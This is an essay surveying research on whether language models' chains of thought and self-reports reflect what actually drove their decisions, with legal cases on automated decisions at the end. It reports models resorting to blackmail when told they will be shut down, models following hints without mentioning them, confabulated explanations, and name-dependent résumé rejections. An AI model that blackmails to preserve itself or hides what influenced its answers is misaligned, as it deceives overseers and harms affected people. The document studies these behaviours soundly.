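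According to Claude's judgements, models were most likely to mention hints that involved breaking a rule. Young suggests that training may encourage models to point out ethical violations, whereas admitting that they deferred to an expert or to an earlier answer may conflict with their training to reason independently.

The choice of judge makes a large difference, especially for the professor hint. A chain of thought might mention the hint without giving it as a reason, for example by including the sentence "The professor believes it is B, but I should check" and then arguing for B without returning to the professor. In Young's figures, some models change rank a lot between the two methods, although Young holds that the ranking is stable. Qwen3.5-27B comes first by the second method and seventh by Claude's judgements, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think moves from ninth to third.

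Results for the same model also vary between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's figure to more explicit hints, a broader definition of mentioning, and possible updates to the model. So we can't treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1, although the comparison within Chua and Evans's study is good evidence that reasoning models mention such cues more often. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that nobody has a record of a model's actual reasoning to check the scores against.

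In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They measured how often each model followed a simple hint to a wrong option without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 for GPT-5.5. So newer models still follow hints without mentioning them, and more capable models don't necessarily do this less often.

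Someone who reads only the final answer learns even less. In Young's study, keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, so there was little reason for the final answer to include an explanation. The difference would still matter to Nadia if the lender sent her only the final answer.

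### What an unmentioned hint shows

On Davidson's account, a reason explains an action only if it made the difference, in the right way, to what the agent did. The hint experiment shows that the hint made the difference in most of the changed answers. If the chain of thought for one of these answers gives only facts about chemistry, those facts are at best part of the explanation for the answer.

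However, a hint that changes an answer is not always a reason for it. A professor's opinion is evidence that a person could sensibly rely on, but an option's position in the list is not. If a model tends to choose whichever option comes first, the position is more like the clerk's hunger. We would not call the clerk's letter dishonest for not mentioning his hunger. But an applicant would want to know that missed lunches lead to refusals, so it is worth testing for such influences whether or not they are reasons.

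Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought may be incomplete without being unfaithful. No short text can include everything that influenced a calculation spread across a large network. Their paper responds to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues that chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that people rely on them too much in fields such as medicine and law.

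Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result on three small models, which left out at least 80% of the hints that had changed their answers. They then replaced each chain of thought that left out the hint with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the written reasoning had contributed to those answers.

They also had the models answer each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4b and the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 attempts. They infer that the model often leaves out the professor because it can't include everything. But a model that mentions the professor only 13% of the time would have about an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). Someone who reads only one chain of thought would still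 usually miss the professor's influence. For the hints in attached data and visual markings, extra attempts made almost no difference.

They are right that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning irrelevant. But what a text leaves out matters when we judge a decision, as with the grudge the clerk left out of his letter.

The problem also arises when researchers don't plant a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and also when asked whether river B is longer than river A.

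### Resampling a stated reason

The hint experiment tests whether something other than the stated reasons influenced the answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested the stated reasons themselves.

Suppose a model's reasoning about Nadia includes the sentence "She has lived at her address for only a year." To test it, the researchers would keep everything before that sentence and have the model write the rest again 100 times. They would select the runs in which the new sentence at that point means something else, and compare the decisions in those runs with the decisions when the original sentence is there. They measure the difference as

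importance = Σ p′(a) × log[p′(a) / p(a)]

where p(a) is the probability of outcome a with the sentence and p′(a) is its probability without it. The measure is zero if removing the sentence changes nothing. If Nadia's chance of refusal fell from 50% to 30%, it would be about 0.08.

This first version of the test has a weakness, because the model may make the same point again two sentences later. The researchers remove the point each time it returns, and call the number of rounds this takes the sentence's resilience. A second version of the measure uses only runs in which the point never returns.

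Macar and colleagues had the model generate replacement sentences from the preceding text, whereas earlier researchers had written them by hand. They explain that models often ignored inserted sentences that they would not have written in that context. The model's own replacements had larger and more consistent effects.

They applied the method to four open-weight models in an invented scenario. A model working as a company's assistant learns that the company is about to shut it down, and in some runs it responds with blackmail. In those runs, the model's reasoning often includes sentences about the importance of its own survival. If we take those sentences at face value, the model resorted to blackmail to survive.

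The sentences about survival had almost no effect on the decision. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of roughly two to four percentage points in a choice between two equally likely outcomes. They were also the easiest kind to remove, and usually did not reappear after one to four rounds. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about survival are closer to after-the-fact rationalisations than to causes of the decision.

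They rightly call this a null finding and do not claim that self-preservation plays no part. Removing a sentence from the reasoning leaves the news of the shutdown in the prompt, and the model can still respond to it. The clerk would still have wanted revenge if he had never muttered "I'll get him for that complaint". The experiment therefore shows that writing the sentence made little difference, but the consideration itself may still have mattered. Researchers could test this by removing the threat of shutdown from the prompt and measuring how often the model still resorts to blackmail.

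The result for plans is also less informative than it may seem. A written plan to blackmail someone is already close to the act itself. It is more like an intention than a reason, and we would still want to know why the model formed it.

### Reasoning that leans towards the hint

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to find out how an unmentioned hint reaches the answer. They took 40 MMLU questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a small DeepSeek model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they selected a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the question, added the first part of that chain of thought, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with one more sentence of the chain each time.

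The more of the old reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer, although it had never seen the hint. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to bring up and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait", which models often use when they start to correct themselves, appeared 30% less often when the model was given a hint.

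This changes how we should interpret Turpin's result, because the hint can work by slanting the written reasoning in ways a reader would not notice, rather than by bypassing it. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. Similarly, the clerk's grudge might have led him to search the file for faults until he found the old bill. The bill would then have been part of how he reached the refusal, but the letter would still not explain why he had searched so hard.

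The same seems to happen when models assess job applicants. Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B eight résumés for a post in information technology, changing only the name to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. The chains of thought in such tests almost never mention gender or ethnicity. But some kinds of sentence made rejection more likely, such as those saying a past role was too senior for the post, and how often the model wrote them depended partly on the name. In a statistical model of the decisions, the sentences that appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on average, although the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. An applicant told that she was overqualified would learn a reason that helped cause her rejection, but not that the model might not have raised it under another name.

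### Tasks that need written reasoning

Many hints in these experiments are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. If the hint is that the answer is A, one pass through the network's layers is enough to pick A. But the network can do only limited calculation before it produces the next word, so for a harder problem it has to write down intermediate results. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the written reasoning is much more reliable in such cases, because the model can't do the work without it.

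To test this, METR made hints harder to use, such as an email giving the answer as four more than the solution to a brainteaser. They examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to work out the hint. There were only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the hint.

This is strong evidence that the steps appear in the text, but METR's standard does not require an honest account of where they came from. In one example, the hint is "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense because the calculation is there. A stricter standard would require the model to mention the hint, and the models did not do so reliably even when the hints were complex. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the hints, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet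 otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

Dhoot and Hao obtained a similar result on newer models. One of their complex hints says the answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the result is 26 mod 4 = 2, which points to C. Models rarely followed such hints without showing the calculation. The rate was at most 5 percentage points above the rate with no hint, compared with up to 38 points for simple hints.

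Part of this contrast may come from the scoring. A simple hint counted as mentioned only if the model attributed its answer to it, while a complex hint counted if the model wrote out the calculation. Dhoot and Hao also note that models may be less likely to follow complex hints. When they varied the kinds of hint, they found little connection between how much a model needed written reasoning and how often it left out the hint. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply large numbers without writing anything down. Models often wrote out steps that they could have done silently, so they may reveal their use of hints as much from habits learned in training as from necessity.

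Bürger and colleagues provide the most serious evidence against relying on necessity. They gave the small model Qwen3-8B patients' records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They removed one fact from a record, such as the patient's sex, and compared about a thousand answers given with the fact to about a thousand given without it. They then considered only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without written reasoning.

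The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in these cases, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never presented either as a factor. The diagnoses were correct, so the model may have used these facts sensibly, but a doctor reading its reasoning would not know it had used them.

Perhaps the model needed to write out some other part of the problem, such as converting laboratory values, and took the patient's sex into account silently at the end. Bürger and colleagues tested this by adding the missing fact only after the model had settled on an answer in its reasoning. The effect was then only about 7% as large as usual for sex and 14% as large for the thyroxine entry. So most of the influence must have come earlier, by changing the course of the reasoning, as the professor's opinion did in the experiment by Macar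 and colleagues.

These results are compatible with METR's, because the models METR tested had to work out the hint, whereas a patient's sex can affect a diagnosis without being worked out. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to become reliable about a factor when the model needs many consecutive steps to deal with that factor in particular. They have not tested this. The largest model they studied had 31 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

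If a language model had to calculate whether Nadia could afford her repayments, its reasoning would therefore probably include the calculation. It might not mention that her name or her neighbourhood had made the model look harder for problems. An auditor could discover such an influence by changing the name and comparing many decisions. This would show how often the influence occurs but, as Bürger and colleagues point out, not whether it affected a particular answer. The auditor might find, for example, that names influence at least a fifth of refusals, and still not know whether Nadia's was one of them.

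## Models that report what weighed in their decisions

An auditor could ask the model how heavily it weighs each fact instead of comparing many decisions. Normally nobody can check the answer, because nobody knows the true weights. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by training models to decide according to weights that the researchers had set.

### Hidden weights for choosing a flat

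The researchers used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and 100 imaginary choosers who each make one kind of decision. Macbeth chooses between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differ in five attributes. For each chooser, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. To score an option, they put its attribute values on a common scale, multiplied each by its weight, and added the results. The chooser takes the option with the higher score.

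The numbers in this example are invented, with values between 0 and 1.

| | Macbeth's weight | Flat A | Flat B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −40 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −36 | −16 |
| Ceiling height | 70 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 14 | 56 |
| Natural light | −20 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −12 | −2 |
| Quiet | 90 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 72 | 27 |
| Shops within walking distance | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 | 9 |
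| Total | | | | 41 | 74 |

This Macbeth takes flat B, even though he cares most about quiet and flat A is quieter. He also prefers small, dark flats, which few people do. Because the weights are random, a model can't guess them from what people usually like.

The researchers trained each model on 50 choices by each chooser. The examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights. The researchers then gave the models new pairs of options and inferred the weights they were using from their choices. These correlated strongly with the intended weights (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship).

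In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models pairs of options and asked how heavily they had weighted each attribute in deciding, on a scale from −100 to 100. The models had to report the weights without stating a decision, so they could not infer the weights from their choices. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the weights the models actually used.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
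|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, which had not seen the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New choosers, before training on correct reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New choosers, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The researchers further trained the models on the right weights for half of the choosers and tested them on the other half. They also tested whether the improvement carried over to 100 new choosers, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had not been trained on any weights for these choosers and relied on their own ideas of what such a person would like.

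The improvement on new choosers matters most in practice, because a lender would want to know about a model's ordinary decisions. But this part of the experiment lacks the main safeguard of the first part, which was that the weights were random. If a model associates being poor with wanting cheap cereal, that association could produce both its choice for a poor man and its report of what weighed in that choice. Training may have taught the models to report such associations more accurately without improving their access to how they decide.

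One person could not fully rely on even the best of these reports. If we assume both sets of weights follow bell curves centred on zero, a correlation of 0.54 means that a report gets the direction of a weight right about 68% of the time, and 0.75 means about 77%. Even at the higher correlation, roughly one report in four would be wrong about whether a fact counted for or against an applicant.

### An addition explained the school way

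Models can also describe a method they did not use. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It found that Claude ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the total at about 92, and the other worked out that the last digit was 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

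Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal way of doing it. If so, nothing in training required the explanation to match the calculation. The school method does show that 95 is the right answer, so Claude's explanation would justify that answer. Like the clerk's letter, it is false only as an account of what happened.

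This failure doesn't show that a model would also be wrong about its reasons. "How did you get that?" is a question about method, and people often can't describe their methods either. Few can say how they recognise a friend's face. A model can also repeat the standard explanation of addition, but it had no standard explanation to repeat of why Macbeth dislikes natural light. Models may describe themselves least accurately where people have already written plausible explanations. That would be a problem for Nadia, because people have written a great deal about why lenders refuse loans.

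### Knowing oneself or guessing well

A clerk knows he is hungry without having to watch himself reach for the biscuits, but his colleague has to infer it from what he does. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) also uses hunger to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people don't have. A language model's report can be accurate whether it depends on internal states an outsider can't observe or on evidence anyone could use, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the model has privileged access.

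The table lists ways in which a model could describe itself correctly without privileged access, and how researchers can test for each.

| How the model might get it right | Control |
|---|---|
| It knows what people usually prefer | Use random weights and ask a model that never learned them |
| It reads its own earlier words | Ask in a new conversation, or show the words to another model |
| It learned facts about its behaviour in training | Train another model on the same facts |
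| It resembles other models, which could guess equally well | Compare it with the models most like it |
| It recalls a stored description of itself | Change the internal state and see whether the report changes |

Plunkett and colleagues used the first two controls. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the last explanation remains possible, because training on Macbeth's choices may also have stored the fact that he likes quiet. A person who had studied 50 of his choices could report this preference without knowing anything about her own mind. Plunkett and colleagues accept this and take no position on whether their models introspect, that is, examine their own states.

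Their data could provide a further check, because the weights the models used did not exactly match the intended ones. If a model's reports followed its actual weights where these differed from the intended ones, it would be reporting more than facts about Macbeth. To rule out the possibility that it was reporting facts it had learned about itself, researchers would still need to train a second model on the first one's choices and compare the two models' reports.

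In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did, and they concluded that it had privileged access to information about itself. Song and colleagues object that models generally predict similar models better, and that every model is most similar to itself. They found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would explain.

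*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the same test to predictions of how a model's answer would change if the prompt were different. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained both on data about themselves and on data about each other. Training on data about a model helped both models predict its answers, but each model predicted its own answers no better than the other model did. Both models are small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

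In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song and colleagues make a model's privileged access to its own workings the standard for introspection. Their test case is temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. A model can sometimes tell whether its temperature is high, but high temperatures produce stranger text, and according to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the models' reports relied on such cues, which any reader could use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly reports that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models' temperatures.

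Some evidence also supports privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps another model predict the first model's other answers. The explanation helped more than one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, and this was true for every family tested. However, this advantage could arise because explanations reveal a model's opinions, even if they don't describe how it reached its answer. For example, a model convinced that vitamin C cures colds will probably mention vitamin C in its explanations, which will help readers predict its medical advice.

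*Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence mixed. It includes a study in which models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

### Planting a concept in a model

The last control in the table requires researchers to change a model's internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several versions of Claude. For an introspective report, he requires that:

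- the report is accurate;
- it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report;
- it does not depend on the model reading its own output;
- the model registers that it is in the state before reporting it, and doesn't just have an urge to say a certain word.

Lindsey did not test the fourth condition directly, and he calls this an important limitation.

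To plant a concept such as "dust", he recorded the model's activity when a prompt asked about dust and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activity while it answered whether it detected an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 did this about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported an injected thought.

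Lindsey tested whether planted concepts made the model more likely to answer yes to any question. They did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answered with no. Another version tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought only because this let it talk about the planted concept, such as dust. The prompt invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, but it still detected the planted concept in 18% of 50 trials.

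In one failed trial, Lindsey planted the concept "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but then mentioned that the ocean was calm. The concept had influenced the answer without the model reporting it, just as hints often influence answers without the model mentioning them in its written reasoning. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model gave two answers out of 50 suggesting that it had noticed the planted concept.

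In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers planted a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking the model about it. The text was the same whether or not they had planted anything, so a reader could not have guessed the concept. But under some prompts, the model's answers contained information about it. The researchers describe this as reporting an intervention. They suppose that a trace of the concept remains in the model's activity and that later processing reads it. This explanation doesn't require the model to represent itself as having a thought.

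These experiments provide better evidence of access to internal states than the models' reports in Plunkett and colleagues' study, but the states have less to do with reasons. A model can detect a planted concept without being able to explain why it refused a loan.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer, because it tests the model's reports of whether it meant what it said. He had the model read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he had also planted the concept of bread in its internal activity while it read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up an explanation for why it had thought of bread. Planting the concept after the word had no such effect.

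So the model's judgement depends partly on its activity before the word appeared. Lindsey suggests that the model consults a record of what it intended to say, but recognises that it might instead work out afresh what it would have said, or do something in between. Either way, the made-up explanations are worrying, because once the model had accepted the word, it could give a reason for saying it that had played no part in the word's appearance.

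### People who defend choices they did not make

People do something very similar. In experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues, which Peters describes, people looked at photographs of two faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch, and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this "choice blindness", and use "confabulation" to mean making up an explanation without realizing it.

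Researchers doubted that people know their own reasons well before these experiments began. Plunkett and colleagues cite Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's well-known 1977 paper, *Telling more than we can know*, among studies in which people reported the weights behind their decisions rather inaccurately. People did better in other studies. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of between people's stated and actual weights is about 0.80, from work by Morris and colleagues (2025). GPT-4o-mini came close to this, at 0.75, but only after training on correct reports. Before that training, both models were well below that level.

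In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Officials often rely on intuitions and hunches they can't articulate, and invent reasons afterwards. If we accept their explanations anyway, it is a double standard to reject similar explanations from a machine.

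This is a good objection to anyone who wants a complete causal account from software but accepts a short letter from the clerk. It is weaker against someone who asks more of software because more is possible. The lender can run Nadia's application a thousand times with a different name, but no one can make the clerk decide her case again without remembering the first time. If a better check is easy to run, that is a reason to require it, whether or not we overestimate people. Human confabulation could also be a reason to check officials more carefully.

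### Giving a reason and keeping to it

Peters accepts that people often don't know what caused their decisions. But he thinks the double-standard argument ignores people's tendency to make their later conduct match the reasons they give, which he calls mindshaping. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will face complaints if she hires another with no more experience. If she therefore starts to reject people who lack experience, her explanation will become a better guide to what she does, even if something else caused the first rejection.

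Later experiments on choice blindness provide some evidence for this. When people chose again between the same faces, those the experimenters had tricked tended to choose the face they had defended, not the one they had originally preferred. In a study by Strandberg and colleagues, false feedback about people's political opinions led them to defend views opposite to those they had expressed. The change often lasted a week, especially among people who had given reasons for their supposed view.

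Peters imagines a classifier that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. It relies on ethnicity, but explanation software attributes its prediction to age because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation has no effect on the classifier, so the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. By contrast, a judge who gave age as her reason would tend to pay more attention to age in future. Peters adds that developers would have little reason to make a complex system conform to a simple explanation, because the system would lose the complexity that made it accurate.

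However, Peters needs the experiments to show that people keep to the reasons they give, and they show only that people keep to a choice or an opinion they have defended. If a man says he chose a face because of the earrings, we would have to see whether he later prefers other faces with earrings. Peters also argues that people must usually live up to their stated reasons, because others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. But people can only object to inconsistencies they can see. The town clerk lets most old bills pass, and the man he refused can't know this unless he sees the other files.

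Mindshaping also can't make the explanation given to that applicant true. If the clerk begins to refuse everyone with an old bill to be consistent with his letter, the letter will predict his decisions better, but it will still be false about why he refused the first applicant. Other people will also lose their stalls because he once needed an excuse. Peters recognises that a commitment can't change the cause of a past decision. His reply shows that human explanations can become more reliable, which is enough to reject the claim that people are never more transparent than machines.

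### Models with their earlier statements in view

Peters wrote in 2022 about systems in which one program decides and another explains. When a language model does both in one conversation, its explanation becomes part of the text it uses to make its next decision. Suppose it refuses Nadia's loan, states that one missed payment is enough for a refusal, and then receives Omar's application. The statement can influence its decision on Omar's application, so Peters's argument that there is no feedback does not apply here.

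It still applies between conversations, because a new instance won't have the statement about Nadia unless someone supplies it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gives an example of explanations that weren't carried into later sessions. Six models guessed writers' ages and then explained their guesses. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using words such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. But each session started afresh, so the study can't show whether DeepSeek's self-criticism would have improved its next guess.

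Feedback alone also doesn't amount to self-regulation. Most texts are fairly consistent, so a model trained to continue them may follow its earlier statement as it would any other sentence in the prompt. A person who regulates herself treats her own statement differently from a stranger's, and can withdraw it if it turns out to be mistaken.

Plunkett and colleagues' method could test this, because it measures the weights a model uses. The researchers would estimate a model's weights from a series of choices, ask it to state them, and then estimate them again from new choices in the same conversation. For each attribute, they could calculate

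shift = (new weight − old weight) / (stated weight − old weight)

Suppose a model gives quiet a weight of 90 but says the weight is 50. If its later choices imply a weight of 70, the shift is (70 − 90)/(50 − 90) = 0.5, so the model has moved halfway towards what it said. A shift of 0 would mean that the statement had no effect, and a shift of 1 would mean that the model now decides as it said it did. Attributes whose stated weight was already right would have to be left out, because the formula would divide by zero.

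Several comparisons would help to interpret the result. In one, the model makes the same number of further choices without stating any weights, to check whether its weights drift anyway. In another, the researchers give the model the same numbers but present them as another adviser's weights. If the model's weights move just as far towards those numbers, it is responding to numbers in the prompt and not to having given a reason. The researchers could also insert a false statement as if the model had made it, the equivalent of switching the photographs. People who miss the switch often go on to act as if the false choice were their own, so a similar shift in the model would be a resemblance to people, though an undesirable one.

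A further test would check whether the model's statement also affects other kinds of decision. A person who says that quiet matters little to her in a flat should also care little about it in a hotel room, unless she can explain the difference. If the model's statement affected only its choices between flats, it would look more like a rule for one task than a reason. The researchers could then point out an inconsistency and check whether the model either changes its decisions or gives an explanation that holds in later cases. If the model apologised but kept making the same choices, that would count against self-regulation.

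If a model passed these tests, Peters's reply would fail for decisions within one conversation. The lender could extend the effect to every later application by saving the model's statement about missed payments and adding it to each prompt. But then the lender, rather than the model, would decide which statement to keep, when to replace it and whether anyone checks that the model follows it.

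## Court cases on automated outputs and the state of mind behind them

A court may have to decide whether an automated statement binds the organisation that sent it, even if nobody can be sure that the model will keep to it. In law, the answer often depends on what someone knew, intended or concluded, but when software produces the output, there may be no such person. Judges in Australia and Singapore and a tribunal in Canada have each dealt with this problem differently.

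### A tax letter that nobody had read

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned interest on a tax debt. In November 2014, the Australian Taxation Office sent Joseph Pintarich a statement showing that he owed $1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and about $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, and the request went to an officer called Ian Celantano.

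The two men spoke by telephone in early December. As Pintarich remembered it, Celantano told him that if he could pay by February it would "all be over and done with", and Pintarich asked for this in writing to show his bank. Celantano recorded in his note that he had asked for the tax in full while the office considered the interest. He then typed some details into one of the office's hundreds of template letters, and a computer system produced and sent the letter, which he had not read. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and called this a "payout figure" that included interest.

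Pintarich's bank lent him money based on the letter, and he paid on time. The office then told him that his payment covered only the tax. In 2016, after several more requests, it cancelled only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the letter was already a decision to cancel the roughly $318,000 he owed above $839,115.43, and that the office had no power to decide again.

All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that this payment would clear the whole debt. Two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, still ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay the tax, but had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he could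 not cancel more than $75,000. Nobody else had considered the interest either, so there was no decision to cancel it.

The majority took this test from a 1999 case about a tribunal member who had signed a decision shortly before new submissions arrived. Nobody doubted that he had reached a conclusion, and the dispute was about whether he had made it final. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) notes that the judge who first heard Pintarich's case had required deliberation, assessment or analysis. The majority's test requires only a conclusion, so a hasty decision still counts as a decision.

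The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a mismatch between a letter and its sender's intentions would be rare. They also refused to let Pintarich argue for the first time on appeal that the letter had created a contract, or that the office could not go back on a statement he had relied on, because the office might have called different evidence if he had raised these points at trial. The court therefore did not decide whether he could have won on either of them.

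Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether sending the letter was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test, but Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest and was dealing with a request to do so. Kerr compared the letter to one that an officer dictates and then signs without noticing that it came back with the wrong contents. He also pointed out that a court's order is a decision even if its wording isn't what the judge intended, which is why courts have a procedure for correcting slips.

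Kerr seems right about what people can reasonably be expected to know. Pintarich could not tell from the letter which of its sentences reflected a conclusion an officer had reached. The office accepted that the letter recorded its decision to give him time to pay, and disputed only the part about interest. The majority's rule also lets an agency benefit from its own inattention, because the less an officer thinks about a letter, the stronger the case that he decided nothing.

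In the majority's favour, the law allows officials to cancel interest only if they are satisfied that there are good grounds, and a badly chosen template is not a good ground. But the office could have protected public money by admitting that it had made a decision and arguing that the decision was legally invalid, which Kerr notes it chose not to do.

If every decision required a mental process, a refusal by software alone would not be a decision, and the person refused might have nothing to challenge in court. The majority called their test a general description that may not fit every issue. Kerr thought the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He cited an Australian law on business names under which a computer program's decisions count as the agency's.

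### Ether at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned contracts that two computer systems had made with each other. Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether, and one of its programs placed most of the standing offers on it. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which stopped placing offers to exchange bitcoin and ether. By 19 April, very few of these offers were left. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

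The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written a program that calculated B2C2's prices from other people's offers. The program could not run without any prices, so he had given it a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate in April was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

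Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible. Quoine replied that the contracts were invalid because of a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. If the other party only ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 had known the trades were taking place, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

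Four of the five judges looked to the state of mind of Boonen, the programmer. They reasoned that a deterministic program does only what its programmer has set it to do, so the state of mind behind its offer must be the programmer's. They asked whether Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set that price to take advantage of such mistakes. They also counted anything that he or the person running the program learned before the trades, because otherwise a firm could discover that its program was exploiting other people's mistakes and let it keep running.

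Two academic critics, Low and Mik, had objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority answered that the programmer need only have had that type of mistake in mind. The trial judge had found that Boonen knew the offers might run out but thought it unlikely that anyone would accept his fallback price. He had chosen that price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority accepted these findings, so Boonen lacked the necessary knowledge. They also held that the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, and the court left the amount of damages for later.

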